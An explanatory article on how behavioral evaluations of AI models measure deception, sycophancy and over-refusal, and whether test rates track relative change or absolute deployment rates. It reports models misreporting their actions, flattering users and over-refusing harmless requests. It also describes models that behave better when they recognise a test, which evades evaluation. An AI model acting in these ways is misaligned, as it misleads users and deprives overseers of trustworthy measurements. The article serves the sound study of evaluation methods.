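# Do behavioral evaluations of AI models track relative change better than absolute rates?

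## What a behavioral evaluation measures and what it is asked to tell us

A behavioral evaluation gives an AI model a set of prompts or scenarios and counts how often a defined behavior appears in its responses. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most of the behaviors are unwanted, such as flattering the user, misreporting what the model has done, helping with a crime, or refusing a harmless request. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Academics and government institutes also run their own.

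The result is usually a percentage, which people read in different ways. On one set of coding tasks in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older model o3 gave deceptive responses 47% of the time and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, 17%. A reader might conclude that the new model deceives less, that it deceives about a third as often, or that its users will meet deception in one response out of six. One in six is certainly the wrong figure for ordinary use, because OpenAI built these tasks around obstacles the model could not get past, such as missing network access. People who build and study such tests disagree about whether the test is a safe guide to the direction and size of the improvement.

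### Propensity and capability

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. Behavioral evaluations aim to measure propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in similar words. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks, which may be able to find the most productive allocation and still assign responsibilities by gender or age. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps makers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act, lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities separately, and deception is on both lists.

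*PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of what models would do with dangerous tools when under pressure, found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity to act safely.

Some tests that look behavioral mostly measure ability. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that generates behavioral evaluations automatically. One of the four tests published with it concerns sabotage, and its instructions tell the model to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside its main one. A high score means that the model can sabotage when told to, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would do so unprompted.

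Propensities also differ from capabilities in that more capability rarely hurts on a task, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. A common example is refusal, since a model can refuse too little or too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model success on a test item with a hill-shaped curve, which they get by multiplying a curve that rises once the propensity passes a lower limit by one that falls once it passes an upper limit.

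### Sycophancy, deception and refusal

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user or excessive praise. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a model agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story.

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, so an honest response would be that no image is visible. o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time.

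A model can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to refuse. It can comply with a request it should refuse, such as writing instructions for a weapon, or refuse a request it should meet, such as explaining how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The second error is called over-refusal. Testers need a separate set of prompts for each error, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. One error can become less common while the other becomes more common. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that in cyber-related test cases Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Whether Sonnet 5 is better at refusing therefore depends on how much weight each error is given.

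### From prompts to a percentage

Bloom's test of "delusional sycophancy" has the usual parts of a behavioral evaluation. The behavior is validating a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, such as playing along when a user claims to communicate by telepathy with a pet. The researchers write a description of the behavior and add two example conversations. A second model, Claude Opus 4.1, writes 100 scenarios meant to elicit the behavior and plays the user in each, for up to five turns with the model under test. A grader, which is usually a model but can be a person, decides whether a response shows the behavior. Here the grader is also Opus 4.1, which scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as sycophancy. The share of conversations that score 7 or more is the test rate, which Gupta and colleagues call the elicitation rate. They ran the procedure three times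 for each of 16 models from several developers.

Each of these choices affects the test rate. Suppose that, of 100 conversations, 20 score 7 or above and another 15 score exactly 6. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 6 raises the test rate from 20% to 35% with no change in the model. In Bloom, the test rate also depends partly on how good the simulated user is at drawing out the behavior, because the simulated user keeps trying until the behavior appears or the turns run out.

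Graders need checking against people. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of several candidate graders. Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the conversations exactly as the humans did. But if a grader scored every conversation one point too high, the measured rate would change and the rank correlation would not. The researchers therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most on the low and high scores.

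### Test rate and deployment rate

The test rate is the share of test responses that show the behavior, and the deployment rate is the share of responses in real use that do. To measure the deployment rate, someone has to grade production traffic (real users' conversations with a released model), which usually only the developer has.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know how prevalent a behavior really is in the models they test, so they validated Bloom by comparison. They instructed models to show ten odd traits, including flattery, and checked whether Bloom gave these models higher rates than the same models without the instruction. It did for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model turned out to show about as much. This is decent evidence that Bloom can detect a large difference between two models, but it provides no evidence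 about how often models show a behavior in real use.

A deployment rate also needs a denominator. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) grade only the model's final reply in each sampled conversation, so their rates are shares of responses, which is what "deployment rate" usually means. Anthropic's study of personal guidance counts conversations instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages and among about 0.07% of users active in a given week, a sevenfold difference. These figures describe what users write rather than how the model fails, but a failure rate also depends on the unit counted.

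Rates climb as the unit grows, since a single bad response is enough to spoil the conversation around it. If a model failed in 1% of its responses, independently each time, then 18% of conversations with 20 responses would contain at least one failure. (Real failures probably cluster, which would bring the 18% down.)

The measured rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance. These made up about 6% of all conversations, so sycophantic guidance occurred in roughly half a percent of the total. Within guidance, spirituality had the highest rate, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships. But relationship conversations were far more common and included the largest number of sycophantic conversations, and Anthropic focused its training on them.

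### Four kinds of claim

Write $t_A$ and $t_B$ for the test rates of an old model A and a new model B, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ for their deployment rates. People use test rates to support four kinds of claim about real use:

- Direction: B shows the behavior less often than A, or more often. The test is right if $t_B - t_A$ has the same sign as $d_B - d_A$.
- Ratio: B shows it half as often as A, say. The test is right if $t_B/t_A$ is close to $d_B/d_A$.
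- Rank: B comes third among ten models. The test is right if the test rates put the models in the same order as the deployment rates.
- Level: B shows it in 2% of responses. The test is right if $t_B$, or an estimate worked out from it, is close to $d_B$.

Direction, ratio and rank are all forms of relative change. OpenAI's deception figures show how far these can diverge from absolute rates and from each other.

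| Where OpenAI looked for deception | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | o3 rate divided by gpt-5-thinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an insuperable obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Chart questions with the chart removed | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Conversations representative of real use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

gpt-5-thinking deceives less in every row. The improvement ranges from a factor of 2.3 to nearly 10, and the test rates are 4 to 18 times as high as the rates in representative conversations. Each test covers one kind of situation that earlier models had handled badly, and OpenAI did not offer the tests as estimates of the rates in representative conversations. Those rates come from a monitor that checked the models' written reasoning for many kinds of deception.

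In Bloom, Gupta and colleagues measured self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favor itself when it should be neutral, in four Claude models and ranked them in the same order as Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5. The absolute numbers weren't comparable because the card reported the percentage change in preference when an option bore the model's name, while Bloom reported the share of conversations with a self-preferring choice. Developers also publish comparisons without absolute rates. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its model Fable 5.1 blocked fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

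Perfectly accurate failure rates would also show which of two models fails more often, as Williams and colleagues point out, but fairly accurate rates might not. Suppose A fails in 1.0% of real responses and B in 1.2%, but the test estimates 1.3% for A and 1.0% for B. Both estimates are off by less than a third, yet the test wrongly shows A failing more often. A test that overstates both rates exactly twentyfold is useless for estimating either rate, but it still gives the correct ratio between them. The accuracy of a comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the test's proportional error is the same for both models.

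It is hard to say in general that tests do "better" at one kind of claim than another, because direction and level are scored in different units. The natural score for direction is the share of correct predictions, and random guessing gets half right. For level, Williams and colleagues use multiplicative error, the larger of two rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 4%, estimates of 2% and 8% are both off by a factor of 2. There is no way to convert 80% of directions correct into a factor of 3. The baselines also differ. Someone who assumes that the new model will behave like the old one gets the level nearly right whenever little has changed, but makes no prediction about direction.

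### Challenging and representative prompts

Challenging prompts are test prompts chosen because they are likely to produce failures. Representative prompts are a sample meant to match real use.

Challenging prompts are useful mostly because they produce enough failures to compare models. If a behavior shows up in 1 of every 10,000 real responses, a tester with 1,000 representative prompts will most likely see no failures from either the old model or the new one. On prompts where the old model fails 30% of the time, the same 1,000 responses yield about 300 failures, and a drop to 200 is easy to detect. Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's recent models scored close to perfect on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, so the set no longer registered small changes, and OpenAI built a harder one. Anthropic's stress test for sycophancy goes further by taking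 real conversations in which earlier Claude models behaved sycophantically and having the new model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so the earlier replies make it harder for the new model to stop being sycophantic.

The failure rate on challenging prompts does not show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on its mental-health tests are "not representative of average production traffic". Challenging sets also cover only situations that someone thought of or had already seen go wrong, and Williams and colleagues add that models often recognize such prompts as tests, which may change how they behave. Representative prompts can reveal failures that nobody was looking for, and the failure rate on them is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

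OpenAI describes the conversations in its harder set of disallowed requests as both representative of production data and designed to be more challenging. Prompts selected for difficulty should be labeled as challenging, even if they came from real users.

### Who uses the numbers

Developers use behavioral evaluations to decide whether to release a model and to check whether a repair has worked. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, then trained GPT-5 against the behavior and compared the two models. A lower rate of the behavior in the new model is enough to show that such a repair helped, and the ratio of the two rates shows how much.

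Regulation also uses comparison. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer assesses a model's risks before putting it on the market and normally brings in independent outside evaluators. The developer may do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. That judgment is relative, but the reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable.

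Customers and journalists who compare developers want a ranking, and they can use results like Bloom's for 16 models. Researchers may want to know what drives a behavior. *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measures how 12 features of a model's surroundings change its propensity for unsanctioned behavior. Like ranking, this requires measuring differences more than absolute levels.

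Estimating harm requires an absolute rate, because the amount of harm depends on the rate times the volume of use. At the 2.1% that OpenAI measured in representative conversations, a million gpt-5-thinking responses would contain about 21,000 deceptive ones. Using the rate from the test with the missing charts would raise that estimate to 90,000, and using the rate from the coding tasks would raise it to 170,000.

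## Three answers to the question

People who build and study behavioral evaluations answer the question in three ways. The comparative view, the most common among developers, is that a test can show whether a new model is better than the old one, but not how often either misbehaves in real use. The skeptical view is that comparisons are unreliable too, because a test's error can differ between the two models. The forecasting view is that testers can predict how often a model will misbehave in deployment if they draw the test cases from real use.

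Few people apply just one of these views to every test. OpenAI has published material that supports each of them. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains both challenging prompts for comparison with earlier models and representative prompts for estimating rates.

### The comparative view

In its October 2025 report on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, OpenAI warned that error rates on hard test cases do not represent average traffic, but wrote that these cases "help us measure progress more precisely". Anthropic takes the same position in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It describes the scores from its automated audit as "valuable primarily for comparing models". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives safety results as changes from an earlier Gemini model, such as +0.11% for safety across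 languages, rather than as levels.

One reason to prefer comparisons is that absolute rates are hard to measure, even for a developer with full access to production traffic. OpenAI points out that conversations showing signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported figure a lot. It compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose 100 of a million messages show the signs, and a detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 messages, of which about 10,000 are false alarms. If an engineer then halves the false-alarm rate, the number of flagged messages also falls by nearly half, even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

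Comparing two models avoids much of this problem because both get the same prompts and the same grader. When OpenAI had clinicians rate an old and a new model's responses to difficult conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A stricter panel would have found more failures in the old model, but probably in the new one as well.

Anthropic's reason is the mix of scenarios in its audit. An AI investigator runs about 4,100 sessions with each model, working from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scores each session on several dozen kinds of behavior. A session about personal finance therefore gets a score for harmful sexual content, which is unlikely to come up. The average score for such a behavior depends heavily on how many scenarios give the model an occasion for it, and adding more of them could raise the average without any change in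 the model. But every model gets the same scenarios, so a difference between two averages is still informative. Anthropic therefore interprets its results by comparing models, and Mythos 5.1 came out slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

A test can get the direction of change right even if it overstates the two models' failure rates by different factors. Suppose the old model fails in 2% of real responses and the new one in 1%, and the test overstates the old model's rate tenfold, reporting 20%. The test would have to overstate the new model's rate more than twentyfold to get the direction wrong. The factors can differ more when the true improvement is larger.

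To compare two models, testers have to run both on the same version of the test. Google warns that it has improved its evaluations, so its new results are not directly comparable with those in earlier Gemini model cards. OpenAI compares GPT-5.4 with the latest versions of its earlier models, whose scores may differ slightly from the ones it published at launch.

Developers can also point to cases in which results in real use changed in the same direction as test results. In all three areas that OpenAI's October 2025 report covers, the updated model did better both on the hard test and in production traffic. But OpenAI used the same definitions of a bad response for both sets of figures, so a mistake in those definitions would affect both.

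This argument depends mostly on the claim that a test's errors affect both models about equally. The blind spots Anthropic lists in its audit give some reason to doubt that. Anthropic sparingly starts sessions from real internal conversations, partly because one model's conversations are unlike those a newer model would have produced. It also warns that flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some models may be better than others at spotting those flaws.

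### The skeptical view

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed in getting harmful behavior out of a model. Their first objection is that two rates may measure different things. Comparing two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other would be absurd, but they find similar mismatches in AI testing. In one comparison, the attack method that scored 89% drew 392 responses for each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the method that scored 31% got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

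Giving both models the same test removes this mismatch, but the grader can still treat the models differently. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, models A and B each respond harmfully to half of the prompts, and the grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. But it flags B's responses more readily, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 30% of the harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for A. The measured rates of harmful responses are 60% for B and 46% for A, although the models are equally safe.

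Two different graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe way of responding for harmful behavior, an error they rarely made with other models. To rule out such errors, a tester has to measure the grader's accuracy separately for each model, which Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely do. A grader may also be biased if it is one of the models under comparison, as Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's audit. Anthropic checks whether its models judge a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it, and it found slight leniency in Mythos 5.1, which was not the judge in the audit.

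Rankings can also depend on how the evaluation is set up. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied settings such as the wording of the instructions and the scoring method, and on every benchmark they tried, some change reversed the order of two models. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, they produced all six possible orders of three models. They tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and do not claim that the result holds for others. Still, a customer who reads that one company's model is safer than another's usually can't tell whether a different reasonable setup would have reversed the order.

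A developer that compares its new model with its old one can keep the test settings fixed, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, can still distort the comparison. If newer models recognize tests more often, and models behave better when they recognize one, the rate of bad behavior measured in tests will fall from one model to the next even if behavior in real use stays the same.

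Suppose two versions of a model each misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't suspect a test and in 2% when they do. The old version suspects a test in 10% of test cases and the new version in 60%, and neither suspects one in real use. The test rate falls from 9.2% to 5.2%, although both versions misbehave in 10% of real cases. If the new version instead misbehaved in 12% of cases when it didn't suspect a test, its test rate would be 6%, and it would still look like an improvement despite being worse in real use.

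There is evidence for both premises. Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* covers work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He describes a training run in which voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage. Covert misbehavior became more common when researchers removed reasoning in which a model mentioned being tested, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. Hobbhahn also expects current training methods to produce this awareness by default, and doesn't see it as one company's mistake. It rose even after Apollo had filtered out the training examples that contained it.

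The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called its "most aligned" model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". OpenAI has since written that awareness "has already influenced the results" of alignment evaluations, citing work on Sonnet 4.5 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one group of tests of a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said the model had often voiced awareness of being tested, so it did not trust the tests to show how the model would behave in the real situations they imitate.

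People who hold the comparative view can reply that awareness may matter less than this suggests. Anthropic made the scenarios in one of its testing tools more realistic, which cut awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, yet most of the models it tested misbehaved about as often as before. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness significantly more than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects". Both results are evidence against the strongest version of the worry. But about half of the awareness remained after the scenarios became more realistic, and a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Hobbhahn asks how far testers can trust the other 80% of responses when 20% mention a test. He concludes that evaluations now provide a "much lower signal", and that it is unclear how much lower.

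Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and the test measures both accurately. They disagree with the comparative view mainly about the burden of proof, since they want testers to show that the errors in the two rates are alike before drawing a conclusion.

### The forecasting view

Williams and colleagues share several of the skeptics' complaints about traditional tests, but attribute the problems to the choice of prompts. They propose deployment simulation instead. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of replies that show a behavior is the forecast of how often it will occur in deployment. The forecast needs no correction for difficulty, because the sample should be about as hard as real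 use.

A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies should appear about ten times in a random sample of 100,000, though someone still needs a way to detect it. Real conversations also contain few cues that the model is being tested. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones.

Developers can check this kind of forecast by recording the predicted rates before release and running the same graders on production traffic afterwards. Williams and colleagues look at whether the new model introduced any kind of misbehavior that was not on their list, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

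They call accurate rates the most ambitious of these goals, since accuracy "would directly provide directional tracking". The accuracy needed depends on how much the rate changes. The developer can measure the old model's rate in production traffic, so a forecast for the new model gets the direction right whenever its multiplicative error is smaller than the factor by which the true rate changes. If the true rate triples, a forecast that is off by a factor of 2 still shows a rise.

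Williams and colleagues therefore focus mainly on behaviors whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where they could compare the two methods on such changes, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and OpenAI's challenging prompts in 7. The sample is small, but the challenging prompts did about as well as guessing at predicting direction, which is what they should be good at according to the comparative view.

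Supporters of the forecasting view acknowledge its limits. It assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, and usually only the developer has recent traffic to replay. Graders can be wrong here too. A random sample can also miss very rare failures, so Williams and colleagues still want traditional tests for those.

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI used the method to estimate that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations in 100,000. It expected fewer violations in production because other safeguards also act on the model's outputs. OpenAI treated the estimates cautiously, using them "primarily as a check for potentially concerning regressions", so the forecast rates served mainly for comparison.

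The GPT-5.4 card also contains a much simpler way to estimate an absolute rate from a test result. OpenAI chose the prompts in its gender bias test to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that one factor fits every model.

### Where the three views part

Four factual questions separate the views.

- Do a test's errors fall equally on both models? The comparative view needs the errors to be close enough that they don't outweigh the true difference. Skeptics expect graders and prompts to affect each model differently. On the forecasting view, testers should try to make the errors small instead of relying on them to cancel, but a small error can still reverse a small difference. Grader accuracy for each model would help settle this, as would test rates and deployment rates for the same series of models.

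- Does the order of the models survive a new setup? A developer can keep its setup fixed from one release to the next, but that makes the answer repeatable without making it right. If reasonable setups disagree, someone has to choose between them. The forecasting view supplies a reason to choose: the best setup is the one closest to what users will get.

- Do models treat tests like real use? The comparative view can tolerate awareness if it is equally common in both models and has the same effect on them, or if it has little effect on either. The forecasting view needs models to respond to replayed conversations as they would to live ones. Skeptics doubt that testers can confirm either, because a model may not voice its suspicions.

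- Can anyone check the levels afterwards? The forecasting view depends on it, and a developer with production traffic can do it for common behaviors. The same check can show whether a traditional test got the direction right, so it bears on the comparative view as well. Outside testers rarely have the traffic. For behaviors that almost never occur in real use, even the developer may have too few cases to tell whether the forecast or the comparison was correct.

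## When a test's error cancels out of a comparison

The comparative view depends on a test's errors affecting both models about equally. One of the largest errors comes from the choice of prompts, because a test's mix of prompts almost never matches that of real use. In some conditions this error cancels out when a tester compares two models, but in others it reverses the result.

### Rates as weighted sums

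Sort all prompts into kinds, such as recipe requests, coding questions and messages from people in distress, and number the kinds $k = 1, 2, \dots$ For a model $m$, let $p_k(m)$ be the share of its responses to prompts of kind $k$ that show the behavior. Let $w_k$ be the share of real prompts that belong to kind $k$, and $v_k$ the share of test prompts that do. The deployment rate and the test rate are then

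$$d_m = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(m), \qquad t_m = \sum_k v_k\,p_k(m).$$

The failure rates $p_k(m)$ are the same in both sums, and only the weights differ. (This leaves out grading mistakes and any tendency of the model to behave differently in a test.)

Suppose that 99% of real prompts are ordinary and 1% are hard, and that a developer tests only on hard ones.

| | Failure rate on ordinary prompts | Failure rate on hard prompts (the test rate) | Deployment rate |
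|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1% | 40% | 0.499% |
| New model | 0.5% | 10% | 0.595% |

The test rate falls by 75%, while the deployment rate rises by about 19%. The new model fails 30 percentage points less often on hard prompts, but these make up only 1% of use, so the improvement lowers the deployment rate by only 0.3 points. Its failure rate on ordinary prompts rises by 0.4 points, which adds almost 0.4 points to the deployment rate because nearly all use involves ordinary prompts. This could happen if the developer trained the new model to stop flattering users who demand agreement, while another change in the same release made it flatter people slightly more in everyday conversations.

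Hard prompts cause 80% of the old model's failures in real use (0.4 of the 0.499 points). A test can therefore cover most of the failures that users meet and still get the direction wrong. Rewriting the ratio of the deployment rates of an old model A and a new model B shows why:

$$\frac{d_B}{d_A} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,p_k(A)}{d_A}\cdot\frac{p_k(B)}{p_k(A)}.$$

The first fraction is the share of the old model's real failures that come from kind $k$, and the second is the factor by which the failure rate on that kind changed. In the example, 80% of the failures fell to a quarter of their old rate and the other 20% grew fivefold, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.2. The ratio of the test rates follows the same formula, with $v_k$ and $t_A$ in place of $w_k$ and $d_A$.

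If the failure rate changes by the same proportion on every kind of prompt, the test gives the exact ratio of the new rate to the old, whatever its mix of prompts. If the new model had failed on 0.025% of ordinary prompts, a quarter of the old rate, the deployment rate would also have fallen by 75%, to about 0.125%.

Getting the direction of a change right requires weaker assumptions than getting its size right. If the new model is no worse than the old one on any kind of prompt, its rate of bad behavior in deployment can't be higher on the same mix of prompts, whatever that mix is. A developer who sees an improvement on hard prompts should therefore check whether the model got worse on other kinds.

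A "kind" can also be a setting, such as whether step-by-step reasoning is on. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked it questions that offered more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning on, the model declined these offers about 1 percentage point less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the difference was 30 points. If a tenth of real use had reasoning off, the model would decline about 4 points less often across all use, but a test with reasoning always on would show a drop of only about 1 point.

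Changing how much each part of a test counts often affects models' scores more than their ranking. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the urgency of medical cases, using cases from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed some models' accuracy by up to 13.5 points. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B last, though leaving out one of the sources moved a model by five places.

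### What each kind of error leaves intact

The relation between test rates and deployment rates limits what a comparison can recover, whatever causes the error. In the table, the old model has a deployment rate of 2% and the new one has a rate of 1%.

| Error | Example | Test rates, old and new | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor | Test rates are ten times too high | 20% and 10% | Ratio, direction, rank |
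| Common added amount | Test rates are three points too high | 5% and 4% | Difference, direction, rank |
| Common increasing function | Tester counts prompts with at least one failure in 100 responses | 87% and 63% | Direction, rank |
| Error that depends on the model | Test rate is 5 times too high for the old model, 15 times for the new | 10% and 15% | Nothing for certain |

When the test adds a fixed amount to the real rate, halving the real rate looks like a fall of only a fifth. In the third row, each response fails independently at the deployment rate, so a rate of 1% becomes a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of at least one failure in 100 responses. The order of the results is still right, but neither their ratio nor their difference is meaningful for real use.

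Graders can produce any of these errors. A grader that misses a fixed share of failures scales both rates by the same factor, and one that wrongly flags a fixed share of good responses adds nearly the same amount to both when failures are rare. Kaplan argues that a grader can be less capable than the models it grades, because its biases cancel as long as they are the same before and after a change. In one check, Kaplan's classifier recognized only 77% of the harmful answers in a set of medical advice, so the rates of harmful advice in the study are too low. But with reasoning off, that rate rose from 0% to 54% as the harmful share of the training data went from 0% to 100%, and a constant bias could not produce that increase.

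Kaplan names two limits to this argument. A judge can't detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, and a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will fool any judge. It is also hard to verify that the biases are the same. As support, Kaplan offers a null test, which compares two sets of responses from one model and should find no difference. This rules out spurious differences between two samples from the same model, but it can't show that the judge treats two different models alike. The grader in Chouldechova and colleagues' example would pass the null test even though it flagged one model's responses more readily than the other's.

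Suppose a tester knows only that each test rate is within a factor of $f$ of the deployment rate. The ratio between two models' rates is then known only to within a factor of $f^2$, because one rate may be too high and the other too low. With $f = 2$, a true halving could look like anything between an eightfold drop and a doubling. If both rates are off by the same factor in the same direction, the ratio is exact. If a developer has measured the old model's rate in production traffic, only the new model's rate is uncertain, so the ratio is known to within a factor of $f$.

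Most tests probably fall somewhere between independent and identical errors. Write $e_m = \log(t_m/d_m)$ for the error in model $m$'s rate, so that the error in the ratio is $e_B - e_A$. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_B - e_A) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

This is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the variance for a single level, only if $\rho$ is greater than one half. Any constant bias that the two models share also cancels out of the ratio but remains in the levels. If a set of challenging prompts overstates every rate about tenfold, its ratios will usually be much more accurate than its levels. Representative prompts have little bias to cancel, so a ratio can easily be less accurate than the two levels used to calculate it.

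### Noise and the number of prompts

Even with no bias at all, two models with the same failure rate will rarely show exactly the same number of failures. To tell a rate $p_A$ from a rate $p_B$, a tester who gives each model its own random sample of prompts needs about

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

prompts per model. The first factor sets the tolerance for mistakes. It is about 7.85 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

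Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% then takes about 680 prompts per model. Detecting the same proportional rise from 0.05% to 0.075% takes about 157,000. In both cases the tester sees 70 to 80 failures from the old model, so the number of prompts needed depends mostly on how many it takes to produce one failure. This is the main reason for using hard prompts.

More prompts reduce noise but not bias. In the earlier example, a few dozen hard prompts per model would be enough to show the fall from 40% to 10%. A million would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion about real use. Detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would take about 2,900 ordinary prompts per model, which is feasible. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take about 29,000.

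Giving both models the same prompts cuts the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows by how much. For failure rates measured on $n$ shared prompts, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2r\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}{n}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' failures, which is positive if they tend to fail on the same prompts. If $r$ were 0.5, detecting the rise from 10% to 15% would take about 350 shared prompts instead of 680 separate ones for each model. Sharing prompts takes no extra work, but the saving is small when failures are spread almost at random across prompts.

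*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of ability such as coding and mathematics. On many tests, the paired difference between two models was about as noisy as one model's score. Pairing therefore roughly offsets the noise added by the second score, but it doesn't make comparing two models much more precise than measuring one.

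Also averaging several responses to each prompt brings a larger gain, because much of the noise comes from models answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at 11 percentage points with neither technique, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both.

Reworded copies of a question add less information than new questions. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two topics and had another model produce six versions of each question. The similarity among versions as much as tripled the variance of a comparison. Kaplan calculated that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. Some published studies of such rates use as few as eight questions.

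Noise matters most when models have similar scores. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, re-analyzed a public ranking of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well 12 models predict the effects of changes inside companies, and compares their ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.92, and the same five models led both. But one of them dropped from second to fifth, among models whose scores on the real changes were nearly tied.

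### Floors and ceilings

A test stops showing differences between two models when both almost never fail, as on OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, or when both almost always fail. If a test is so hard that the old model fails 99% of the time and the new one 97%, the failure rate has barely changed, even though the new model succeeds three times as often. Near both extremes, the test rate barely changes as the deployment rate changes, so even the models' ranking depends on chance.

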